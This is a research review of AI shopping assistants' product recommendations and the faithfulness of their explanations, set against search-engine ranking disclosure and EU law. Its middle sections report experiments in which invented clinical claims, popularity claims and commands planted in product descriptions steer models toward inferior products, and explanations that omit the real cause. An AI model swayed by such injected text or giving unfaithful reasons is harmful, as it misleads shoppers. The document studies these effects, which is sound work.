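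Chu and Hou measured what influenced the models' choices but did not score the reasons the models gave. They checked the wording of only 21 replies, in which a model had chosen the real brand despite its worse specifications, and none mentioned a product feature that was missing from the prompt. Chu and Hou take this as evidence that the models weren't recalling product facts from training, but concede that hidden associations may have played a part. The replies would look the same if those associations had changed the choice and the models hadn't mentioned them.

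The deciding step can also happen before the model sees any products. In a small test with a search step, software gave the model only the five products whose descriptions best matched the request. CeraVe, the real brand, was never among them, so its recommendation rate fell from 100% to 0%. When the software gave the model all ten products, the rate returned to 100%. The model can explain its choice among the five products it received, but it can't report that the search step excluded CeraVe.

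### Invented evidence and sales pressure

Chu and Hou next kept the specifications identical and added a marketing message to one invented brand's description. The table shows how often that brand beat the real one. Without a message, it won about 4% of the time.

| Type of message | Overall | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as an invented clinical trial | 73.3% | 99% | 69% | 55% |
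| Social proof, such as user testimonials | 50.7% | 81% | 69% | 7% |
| Anchoring, which sets a figure for comparison | 12.9% | 3% | 34% | 0% |
| Scarcity, such as a claim of limited stock | 11.6% | 1% | 32% | 0% |
| Loss aversion, which stresses what the buyer could lose | 9.6% | 2% | 25% | 0% |

On average, an authority claim had the same effect as 0.17 extra stars. Stronger claims did not always work better. A more aggressive version raised GPT's rate to 92.5% but cut Claude's to 8.8%.

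If a model chose a cream because of an invented trial and explained that "a clinical trial supports it", the explanation would be faithful but false. Checking whether the claim influenced the choice would only confirm that it did, so someone would also have to check whether the trial exists.

The effect of a claim depended on what the rival products claimed. When one invented brand used authority language, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. It recovered to 55.0% when three invented brands used it, 75.4% when six did and 93.8% when all nine did. A clinical claim may therefore be the reason a product is recommended from one list and make no difference on another, even with the same product description. An explanation based only on the recommended product can't capture this.

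In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested similar messages on lists that had a correct answer. In each of their 200 shopping tasks, one product met every requirement in the request and the others each missed one. They added a message to an inferior product and recorded how often the model still chose the right one. The table shows the change in that rate in percentage points.

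| Message added to an inferior product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pressure ("Only 1 Left") | −2.5 | +0.5 | −18.0 | +0.5 |
| Popularity (thousands sold last month) | −24.0 | −28.5 | −19.5 | −18.5 |
| Authority (an invented leading brand) | −10.0 | −9.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| A command to choose this product | −46.0 | +4.5 | −8.5 | −1.5 |

The paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's loss from popularity claims as 24.5 points, but the accuracies it reports, 84.0% and 55.5%, differ by 28.5.

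Popularity claims misled all four models, but sales pressure had a large effect only on GPT-4o. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini was the only model in Chu and Hou's experiment that was often swayed by sales pressure. These models are older, and the differences between them are a reason not to assume that newer ones behave the same way.

The messages mattered most when the choice was close. In a parallel test on job applicants, they had almost no effect on GPT-4o once the best candidate was ahead on two criteria instead of one. A warning against such influences cut GPT-4o's loss from popularity claims in the shopping tasks from 19.5 points to 8.5. Even a model told to disregard a message may respond to it, so a model's claim that it ignored the marketing is weak evidence that the marketing had no effect.

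### Do assistants favour famous brands?

Two audits from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models favour popular brands. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, found that they do. They collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar to 80 Italian questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Web search did not reduce the advantage. With or without it, a brand that people searched for ten times as often as another on Google appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred.

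Malthouse and colleagues found only limited evidence of a bias toward well-known brands. They asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times per model and category. The models never recommended L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer for hiking jackets, or Black+Decker for cordless drills. In most categories, a market-research score for how readily a brand comes to mind had little relation to how prominently the models recommended it.

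The disagreement is mostly about what counts as popular. Monaco and colleagues measured popularity by the number of Google searches for a brand. In Malthouse and colleagues' data, Google search interest was the strongest predictor of a brand's prominence, with a correlation of 0.63. Both results suggest that models favour brands people search for, which are not always the most famous ones. Neither shows that search interest causes the recommendations, since a good product may attract both searches and recommendations.

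Monaco and colleagues isolated the effect of the name by changing the names on real product pages and leaving the rest of the text the same. Four models ranked five pages for each of 24 questions. On average, the altered page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand and product name (3.21) than under invented ones (3.65). The product description can't explain that difference, because it was identical in both versions. Better-known real brands had no significant advantage over lesser-known ones, so the effect seems to depend on whether the model recognizes the name at all.

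An advantage of 0.44 places is small compared with Chu and Hou's 670 wins out of 670. The five pages described different products, which presumably gave the models other reasons to choose between them. Rewriting a page in a more fluent or authoritative style, without adding facts, raised it by only about 0.02 places. Chu and Hou's messages probably worked because they seemed to add new evidence, not because of their tone.

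A model may also search for a brand by name before it reads any pages. When GPT-5.5 answered travel questions, 45% of the brands it mentioned from the most popular fifth were already in its first search query, compared with 7% from the least popular fifth. For insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. If the answer then cites a page about one of these brands, the citation doesn't show that the model searched for the brand by name.

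How users describe their needs also affects what an assistant recommends. In tests by Malthouse and colleagues, models never named Craftsman when asked simply for a cordless drill, but named it in 35.4% of replies to detailed requests, such as one from someone who builds things at weekends. When the request used language from Craftsman's marketing, the figure rose to 81.3%. The explanation "It suits a weekend builder" could therefore be faithful, because the models did not name Craftsman without such a description.

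Assistants differ widely in how confidently they present their choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a first-person preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of ChatGPT replies that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT's recommendations differed about as much between repetitions of a question as they did from those in AI Overviews, so "my pick" may not reflect a settled preference.

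Chu and Hou, Malthouse and colleagues, and Monaco and colleagues all ran their audits through APIs, not the websites that shoppers use. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to OpenAI's API and the ChatGPT site moments apart, the two sets of cited websites overlapped by only 12.0% on average. The influences measured through an API may therefore be stronger or weaker on the site.

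### Stated reasons and measured influences

None of these product studies checked a model's stated reasons against the influences measured in the study. Malthouse and colleagues instructed the models not to give explanations. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues did check stated reasons this way for loans, hiring and university admissions, but those tasks had yes-or-no answers.

In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) list 19 ways the text of product advice can go wrong, such as turning a request for "an SUV or a minivan" into one for an SUV only. They treat the text as advice to check against the request and the product facts, not as a record of how the model reached its choice.

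In one study, researchers asked each model to choose between a car it had recommended earlier and an alternative from an online forum, presenting each pair in both orders. In 25.6% of trials, Llama 8B chose the first car listed in both orders. List order decided those choices, so an explanation that mentioned only the chosen car's merits would have omitted the cause.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A tester could give a model ten products with identical specifications, shuffle the brand names and the order, and ask for a recommendation with a reason. Only the brand name and the position could explain the choice, so the tester could count how often the model's reason mentions either. Chu and Hou have published the models' full replies, which may already contain some of the evidence.

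### When "faithful" means factually correct

Many papers on recommendation explanations report on faithfulness, but Wang and Liu (2026) observe in *Beyond Factual Correctness* that this literature tends to reduce it to factual correctness. By that standard, an explanation passes if the product has the properties the explanation mentions, even if they had no effect on the recommendation.

A tester can check an explanation's facts against a product database, but testing whether it gives the real cause of a recommendation requires access to the ranking system and many runs with altered inputs. Many systems are also trained to write explanations by imitating customer reviews, as *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) describes. A hotel guest who writes "the pool is nice" is describing a stay and doesn't know why a recommender ranked the hotel highly. Researchers then often score the generated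 explanation by how many words it shares with the guest's review.

Wang and Liu object that a true reason can still be wrong for a particular user. Suppose someone who likes warm, funny films is recommended a prison drama about hope and redemption. An explanation that praises the film's realistic depiction of suffering would be accurate but would cite something the user avoids. Their system, PURE, therefore selects facts that fit the user's past preferences before a language model writes the explanation.

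Selecting facts in this way makes an explanation more relevant to the user, but not necessarily more faithful. If the recommender chose the prison drama because it was popular, an explanation about hope would suit the user better but still omit the actual reason for the recommendation.

### Writing the explanation from the ranker's evidence

Another approach is to find out what influenced the ranking system and have a language model put that into words. Sani and colleagues built such a system, also called FIRE, for hotels, films and restaurants:

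1. A language model reads past reviews and extracts users' needs, such as a quiet room, and items' features, such as a gym. Software groups similar phrases together.
2. A prediction model, XGBoost, uses these groups to predict whether the user's opinion of an item will be positive, neutral or negative.
3. A method called SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to the prediction.
4. A language model receives the most influential inputs and the predicted opinion, and writes the explanation.

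SHAP divides the model's output among its inputs so that the contributions add up:

output = average output + φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(n)

Each φ is the contribution of one input and can be positive or negative. If having a gym raises a hotel's score by 0.4 and being far from the shops lowers it by 0.1, the explanation should give more weight to the gym than to the distance.

FIRE predicted opinions about as well as earlier systems. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, compared with 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63 for the best of the others. Its explanations usually matched the predicted opinion in tone. They mentioned the need expressed in the user's review in 50% to 57% of cases, compared with 46% to 50% for PRAG, the strongest earlier system on this measure. For item features, FIRE did better than PRAG on hotels and films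 but slightly worse on restaurants. At least 91% of its sentences were unique, whereas some older systems repeated the same few sentences.

These scores do not measure whether the explanation reports the causes correctly. Agreement with a review shows that the explanation mentions something the user cared about, and the right tone shows only that it fits the prediction. The argument for faithfulness depends on FIRE's design. But FIRE selects inputs by the size of their contribution, whether positive or negative, and the published procedure gives the language model their descriptions without the sign. The language model could therefore present something that counted against a hotel as a reason to stay there.

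Sani and colleagues also count an explanation as a failure if it mentions the user's needs but no feature of the item. This happens when the most influential inputs all describe the user. The item's features may then have had little influence, and a faithful explanation would show that. But they require a good explanation to link a need to a feature, whether or not the prediction depended on such a link.

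In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Walmart researchers Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can pick out the important evidence without seeing the ranking system. They studied which groceries a customer will buy again. They gave the model a card with 28 facts about a customer and a product, such as the number of days since the last purchase. The model estimated how likely the customer was to buy the product again, named exactly three facts as its reasons and wrote a short explanation.

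The researchers then took two separately trained ranking systems, replaced the three cited facts with typical values and measured how much the rankings deteriorated:

gap = ranking quality with all facts − ranking quality with the cited facts replaced

The table shows the gap for one of these systems in NDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top of a ranking matches what customers later bought. A larger gap means the facts mattered more.

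| Who or what chose the three facts | Instacart | Dunnhumby | Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, with access to the ranking system | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.046 | −0.032 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4o, also shown how each fact compared with others | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.012 | −0.015 | 0.074 |
| Random choice | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.019 |

GPT-4o chose about as well as SHAP on the Instacart data but worse than chance on Dunnhumby's. With only 100 customers per dataset, small differences may be noise. The explanations matched the cards much more reliably. Of the numbers checked in 3,599 Instacart explanations, 99.6% were correct. A shopper who reads "you last bought this 12 days ago" can probably trust the number, but can't assume it affected the ranking.

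The test also doesn't show whether the cited facts influenced the language model's own estimate, because the researchers altered the inputs to other systems. They say the gap measures useful evidence, not complete faithfulness.

Cao and colleagues propose having a conventional system rank the products, a separate method identify the evidence that mattered to the ranking, and a language model write the explanation. They did not build this combination. They acknowledge that a fixed template, which can't add plausible reasons of its own, might work just as well as a language model when the evidence is already in a table.

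This approach needs a ranking system whose inputs a person can name. An assistant that chooses a moisturizer while writing its reply has no list of such inputs. A company could have a conventional system choose the product and have the assistant only explain the choice, but the explanation would then depend on what the company passed on to the assistant.

### Advertising

Advertising gives shoppers a reason to ask why an assistant chose a product. According to Chu and Hou, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for US users on its Free and Go plans. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI says it generates answers independently of advertising. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the company extended ads to 31 European markets in August. They cite Lurie and colleagues, who found that ads were most likely to appear with product questions, in 10% to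 14% of sessions.

Anyone can see whether an ad is labeled and separate from the answer, and a researcher can count how often the advertised brand also appears in the answer. Neither check can establish that the answer is independent of the advertising, because that depends on how the system works. The law can require a label where someone has paid for ranking, but a missing label doesn't prove that nobody paid.

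A researcher could compare recommendations before and after a brand starts advertising. Replies vary so much that if ChatGPT named the brand in 60% of them beforehand, detecting a rise to 65% with 80% probability would take about 1,500 replies in each period. Even a clear rise could have other explanations, since a company that buys ads may also rewrite its product pages or receive more press coverage.

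A correlation between advertising and recommendations would not show that payment affects an assistant's answers either. Malthouse and colleagues found that brands with larger general advertising budgets tended to be more prominent in recommendations, even though web search was off and the data did not concern ads in ChatGPT. The correlation almost disappeared once they accounted for search interest and online discussion, so advertisers might be recommended more because they are better known.

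Commercial deals can also influence answers that contain no ads, because they affect which sources an assistant can draw on. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have agreements for real-time access to Reddit, and that OpenAI has a partnership with the publisher Axel Springer. A recommendation based on a Reddit discussion could therefore depend on a contract the shopper cannot see, even if no advertiser influenced it.

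Asking the assistant whether advertisers influenced its recommendation would not help much. If they influenced the training data or the selection of search results, the model might have no information about it, and a sincere-sounding denial could be a guess. A direct test would be to run the same requests with the advertising system on and off, which requires OpenAI's cooperation or access to its systems.

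## What search engines disclose about ranking

A traditional search engine answers a request for the best face moisturizer with a list of links and gives no written reasons for their order, so there is no self-explanation to test. Search companies publish general accounts of how they rank pages, attach short notices to individual results and label advertisements. EU law requires some of these disclosures.

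### How a search engine orders results

Before anyone searches, the engine's software copies pages from the web and builds an index of the words on them. When someone types "best moisturizer", the engine looks up pages that match and gives each one a score. A classic formula, tf-idf, scores the match as follows:

score = Σ (times the word appears on the page) × log(N / n)

The sum runs over the words in the query. N is the number of pages in the index and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. In an invented index of 1 million pages, 300,000 contain "best" and 1,000 contain "moisturizer". With base-10 logarithms, each "best" adds 0.52 to a page's score and each "moisturizer" adds 3. A page with three mentions of "moisturizer" and one of "best" scores 9.5, while a page with one mention of "moisturizer" and ten of "best" scores 8.2. A seller could outrank both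 pages by repeating "moisturizer" a hundred times, but later formulas limit the credit for repetition.

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, added a measure of quality that a seller could not raise just by editing a page. PageRank, which they described in 1998 in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, treats a link as a recommendation:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

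Pages T1 to Tn link to page A, C is the number of links on each of those pages, and d is usually 0.85. If a dermatology site with a PageRank of 4 links to two pages, it adds 1.7 to each one's PageRank. If it links to 40 pages, it adds 0.085 to each.

Modern engines combine many such signals, including how recent a page is and where the user is, and some of the signals come from learned models. Training on past searches and human ratings adjusts these models' weights until the pages people preferred score higher. Google introduced one of these models, RankBrain, in 2015. A learned ranking model poses some of the same problems as a language model because training produces weights without an explanation of them.

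### What Google tells the public

Google's *How Search Works* pages group the ranking factors under five headings: the meaning of the query, the relevance of the page, its quality, its usability, and context such as the user's location. Google says that the weights vary with the query and that freshness, for example, matters more for news than for dictionary definitions. OpenAI's list of shopping factors is similar and also gives no fixed weights.

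Google also publishes its guidelines, more than 170 pages long, for quality raters, the thousands of contractors who judge sample results. Raters assess how trustworthy a page is and how well it meets the need behind a query. Google says their ratings do not directly affect how any site ranks. The guidelines describe what Google wants its systems to reward, but they can't be used to check whether the systems do so.

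A third kind of disclosure concerns a single result. In 2021 Google expanded its "About this result" panel to show some of the factors that connected a page to a query. For a moisturizer guide, the panel might show that the search words appear on the page, that other pages using those words link to it, and that it is in the user's language. Software can fill in the panel from data about the match, so it is less likely than a language model to give a reason that only sounds right. But the guide in ninth place probably matches the query too. The panel helps explain why a page is on the list, but not why it ranks above the others, which a contrastive explanation would cover.

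Google labels paid results "Sponsored" and lets users open a panel about why they are seeing a particular ad. The label separates ads from other results but does not indicate why either group is ordered as it is.

### What stayed secret, and what came out

Search companies give two main reasons for withholding the details of their ranking formulas. Sellers who knew the exact formula could manipulate it, as they did when engines counted words. Competitors could also copy it. Both concerns are reasonable, but this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company's general description is complete.

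Internal Google documentation that appeared online by mistake allows a partial check of the company's public statements about ranking. In May 2024, search marketing specialists Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Mike King of iPullRank published analyses of the documentation, which listed 14,014 attributes, including several counts of clicks and one named "siteAuthority". Google staff had previously denied keeping an overall authority score for websites. In 2019, Google analyst Gary Illyes had dismissed theories about click-through rates and ranking as "made up crap".

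Google confirmed that the documents were genuine and warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information. The warning was fair, because the documents named the attributes without giving their weights, and a named attribute may not affect live rankings.

Evidence from the US government's antitrust case against Google is stronger because witnesses gave it under oath. In October 2023 Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president for search, testified that Navboost, a system that draws on about 13 months of users' clicks, was one of the company's important ranking signals. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, also testified that Google used clicks in ranking and acknowledged that the company had avoided confirming it. One motive was to keep marketers from exploiting the information.

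Google had disclosed more about ranking than Illyes's remark suggests. *How Search Works* had already stated that Google uses aggregated interaction data to judge relevance. That general description contradicted Illyes's dismissive answer to a direct question and was closer to the truth.

The statement about raters was defensible but incomplete. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta's remedies ruling in the same case described RankEmbed, a ranking model that Google trained on search logs and rater scores. Many thousands of these scores together help determine what the model ranks highly, though a low score for one moisturizer guide does not push that guide down the list.

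### The duty to publish ranking parameters

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), known as the platform-to-business (P2B) Regulation, requires search engines and marketplaces to describe their main ranking parameters, which are the criteria and signals they use to order results. The regulation protects businesses that depend on these services to reach customers.

Article 5 requires a search engine to publish the parameters that "individually or collectively are most significant in determining ranking", along with their relative importance. The description must be easy to find, in plain language and up to date. Marketplaces must put theirs in their terms and conditions and also give reasons for the parameters' relative importance. Britain kept the article in its own law after leaving the EU, as Better Regulation's *Article 5 Ranking* records.

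Three further rules in the article limit or extend the duty:

- If a business can pay to influence its ranking, the company must describe how, and what effect payment has.
- If a search engine changes the order in a specific case or removes a website after a complaint from a third party, the website's owner can inspect the complaint.
- A company need not disclose its algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty enable others to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating results. EU protection for trade secrets also continues to apply.

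In 2020, the European Commission issued guidelines to help companies identify and present their main ranking parameters. Under the guidelines, companies should explain the parameters rather than just list them. The guidelines are not binding (Search Engine Land, *New EU regulations compel more transparency for search rankings*).

CeraVe's manufacturer could learn from such a description, for instance, that links from trusted sites count for more than a page's age, but not why its own page ranked fourth on a particular day. The article's rule about complaints comes closest to explaining an individual ranking, but it covers only changes that someone outside the search company requested.

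### Whether the EU has repealed it

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify EU digital law. According to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, the reason is that two later laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, overlap with the regulation and have superseded it.

That reason is weak for search ranking. The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies the Commission has named as gatekeepers, and the Digital Services Act's general rule on ranking parameters covers online platforms, not search engines. Repeal would have left search engines that are not gatekeepers with no equivalent duty to publish their parameters.

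Repeal would also have created a drafting problem because, as Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, the Digital Markets Act relies on the P2B Regulation to define a search engine. The Commission's proposal would have kept that definition in force until the end of 2032, but not Article 5.

In the Council of the EU, member governments moved away from full repeal. The Council's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), does not include Article 5 in its list of articles to delete. In June, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) kept that compromise and restored a requirement to review the remaining articles every three years.

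EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, published the next day, reports that negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has its own position. A 17 November article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, listed under *Digitaler Omnibus*, still treats the bill as a proposal. The EU has therefore not adopted the repeal, and Article 5 remains in force.

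### What consumers and platform users must be told

Directive 2019/2161 amended the EU's law on unfair commercial practices to extend ranking disclosure to consumers as well as businesses. A service that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must explain the main ranking parameters and their relative importance. The explanation must be in a section that shoppers can reach directly from the results. Search engines covered by the P2B Regulation are exempt because they already publish such a description.

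The same directive bans companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for higher ranking. The ban has no exemption for search engines, so a shopper who searches for a moisturizer on a marketplace or on Google must be able to see if a brand paid to come first.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers recommender systems on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which publish material that users supply. A platform must set out in its terms the main parameters of each system and any options for changing them. It must also explain why the system suggests certain information, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between settings, the platform must let them switch easily. Because the required explanation concerns the system's general criteria, a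 platform can comply without giving a reason for any single recommendation.

### Which of these duties reach AI assistants

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This category is for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under the act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so they do not yet apply.

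The designation does not clearly cover everything ChatGPT does. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports that the Commission counts ChatGPT as a search engine because it can respond to users' questions, including by searching the web. But ChatGPT can also answer without searching, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate search from chat. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessments. Until the Commission or a court settles this, OpenAI's duties for a moisturizer recommendation could depend on whether ChatGPT searched the web before writing it.

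Article 27 is worded to cover platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the article does not apply to ChatGPT's search. Under a separate article, very large search engines that use recommender systems must offer an option without profiling. If that applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI might have to offer recommendations that ignore a user's saved memories and past chats. But the act defines a recommender system as one that an online platform uses, so OpenAI could dispute whether it has one.

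The P2B Regulation probably covers ChatGPT's search. Its definition of a search engine is almost the same as the one in the Digital Services Act, and includes services that in principle search all websites and return results "in any format". Its definition of ranking, which EU Monitor reproduces, includes the relevance given to search results "irrespective of the technological means used". An answer that names CeraVe first and two rivals below it gives them different prominence, even though it is written in sentences. However, the designation under one law does not decide whether another applies. A reply written without a web search would also be harder to fit within either definition.

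If Article 5 applies, OpenAI's help page on shopping may not comply, because it lists factors without ranking them by importance. Google's description has a similar gap. Both companies could argue that no single order of importance would be true for every query. That argument is more convincing for a general search engine than for a shopping feature where price, ratings and reviews come up repeatedly.

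The consumer rule on ranking parameters exempts ChatGPT if it counts as a search engine under the P2B Regulation. The rule does cover a marketplace that adds its own AI assistant, provided the assistant lets shoppers search among products from different sellers. The marketplace would then have to state the main parameters behind the assistant's choices, even if its engineers can't identify all of them. The rule doesn't cover a brand that sells only its own products through a chatbot.

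The ban on undisclosed payment applies even if a company doesn't fully understand its model, because the company knows whether a brand has paid for a place in the assistant's results and can label the placement.

### What the designation adds

The new duties will give outsiders more to check, though they will not give a shopper a reason for a particular recommendation. From January, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, submit to independent audits and publish a searchable record of its advertisements. That record would show when a skincare brand began advertising, and outsiders need that date to compare recommendations before and after it.

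The act also lets the Commission require a very large search engine to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. The Commission could use this power to ask for a direct test of whether advertising affects recommendations, or for the results of any such test OpenAI has already run. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that approved researchers will be able to request data for studies of systemic risk. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews divert readers from news sites. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

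### Two kinds of transparency

Suppose a shopper enters "best face moisturizer" into a traditional search engine and then into an AI assistant. The table compares the information each provides about why it returned those results.

| | Search engine's disclosure | Assistant's self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The whole ranking system, with short notices about single results | One recommendation |
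| Who writes it | The company | The language model |
| Whether it changes | Fixed until the company revises it | New wording, and sometimes new reasons, each time |
| What the shopper might read | "Relevance and quality affect ranking" | "It is fragrance-free and dermatologists recommend it" |
| Alternatives on view | A ranked list of competing pages | One pick or a short list |
| Who can check it | Regulators, courts and auditors, using internal documents; outsiders in part, by recording results | Anyone who can repeat the request with changes; the company, by experiments on the model |

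The maker of an AI assistant may also publish a general description, and Google now puts an AI-written summary above many of its lists of search results. The contrast is therefore between two kinds of disclosure, and one company may offer both.

### Was search more transparent?

Traditional search offered very little transparency, if that means letting a shopper find out why one result ranked above another. Nobody outside Google could reconstruct the order of ten moisturizer guides from five headings about relevance and quality. The public description contained one vague sentence about users' clicks, a major signal, while a company representative elsewhere dismissed the idea that clicks affected ranking.

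A stronger argument for search is that its standard list of results included no explanation of why a page came first, so it gave users no false reason. The ranked order could still mislead people. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues secretly reversed the order of some Google results and tracked students' eyes as they searched (*In Google We Trust*, 2007). The students still tended to click near the top, even when the pages there were less relevant. They apparently treated a high position as evidence of quality, even without a written reason.

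The list also showed competing pages, so a shopper who distrusted the first moisturizer guide could open the second. The people Narayanan Venkit and colleagues observed followed more links on Google than on answer engines. Companies could also see their own positions and complain. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The Commission drew on results from around 1.7 billion queries and found that even the most highly ranked rival appeared on average only on page four, so it could show that rivals had lost visibility without needing Google to explain its ranking.

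Researchers can count an assistant's recommendations in a similar way, as the audits of brand preference did. This is harder because the answers vary so much between runs, and because a three-product answer doesn't show whether a missing brand came fourth or was never considered.

Google also knows more about why its search engine ranks pages as it does than OpenAI knows about why its model recommends a product. According to US Justice Department notes of a 2025 interview with Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer, almost every ranking signal was designed by hand, apart from those of learned models such as RankBrain, so that engineers could find and fix faults. Google therefore had much of the information about search that outsiders lacked but chose to withhold it, and a court could order the company to testify. OpenAI can disclose hidden instructions, retrieved pages and commercial agreements,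 but it has no record of why the model's weights favoured "CeraVe". Search companies lose some of this advantage as their engines rely more on learned models.

A fixed public description can also be used as evidence against the company that published it. Lawyers could compare Google's statements about clicks with its engineers' testimony because every reader saw the same statements. If an assistant gives each shopper a differently worded reason, no single text represents the company's position.

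The best counterargument is that a shopper can question an assistant about a single result, which a page of links does not allow. The shopper can ask "Why CeraVe and not Cetaphil?" or "Would you still choose it if I had oily skin?" The reply may mention a difference that the shopper had not considered and can check on the packaging. That difference can justify the purchase even if it did not cause the recommendation.

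Testing the assistant is more informative than asking it what it would do. The shopper can start a new chat, say they have oily skin, and see which cream the assistant recommends, ideally several times. A search user can add "oily skin" to a query and see how the list changes, but can't change one fact about a product without changing the rest. With an assistant, the shopper can paste in two product descriptions, swap the brand names and ask again. If the recommendation follows the brand name rather than the description, the shopper has evidence that the name influenced it, which they couldn't have got from Google's ranking page or the assistant's own reasons.

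## What the law requires when a decision must be explained

A company can publish its ranking parameters without explaining any single result. Other laws give people the right to an explanation of a particular decision about them, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The explanation may give the causes of that decision, the criteria the system applies in general, or a justification, which need not be faithful.

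### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

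Article 15(1)(h) is meant to give them the information they need to do so. On request, the controller, the body that decides why and how to use someone's personal data, must disclose that it makes automated decisions, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to give the same information even without a request.

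In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a bank to avoid the word "solely" by having an employee sign every refusal. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency that calculated the score may then owe the customer an explanation, even though a different company turned the customer away.

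### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what the explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. What it had already told her included a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

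According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Viennese court handling the case saw clear signs that the information the agency had given CK was wrong. That information showed her to have very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal showed that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The agency had apparently given her an unfaithful explanation, and no language model was involved.

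An expert appointed by the Viennese court listed what CK would need to check the explanation:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Viennese court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR entitled her to.

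In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The word "actually" means that the explanation must give the causes of the result. A general description of credit scoring would not be enough, and neither would a sensible reason that played no part in the refusal of CK, who brought the case. The court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding what led to it.

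The controller must explain even a complex calculation in a way that lets the person understand which of their data the system used. The CJEU held that a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step would not meet this duty because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. For example, a lender might say, "If you had lived at your address for two more years, we would have rated you creditworthy." This is a counterfactual, like the ones researchers use to test self-explanations. It identifies a change that would have altered the decision, but it may not cover everything that contributed to it.

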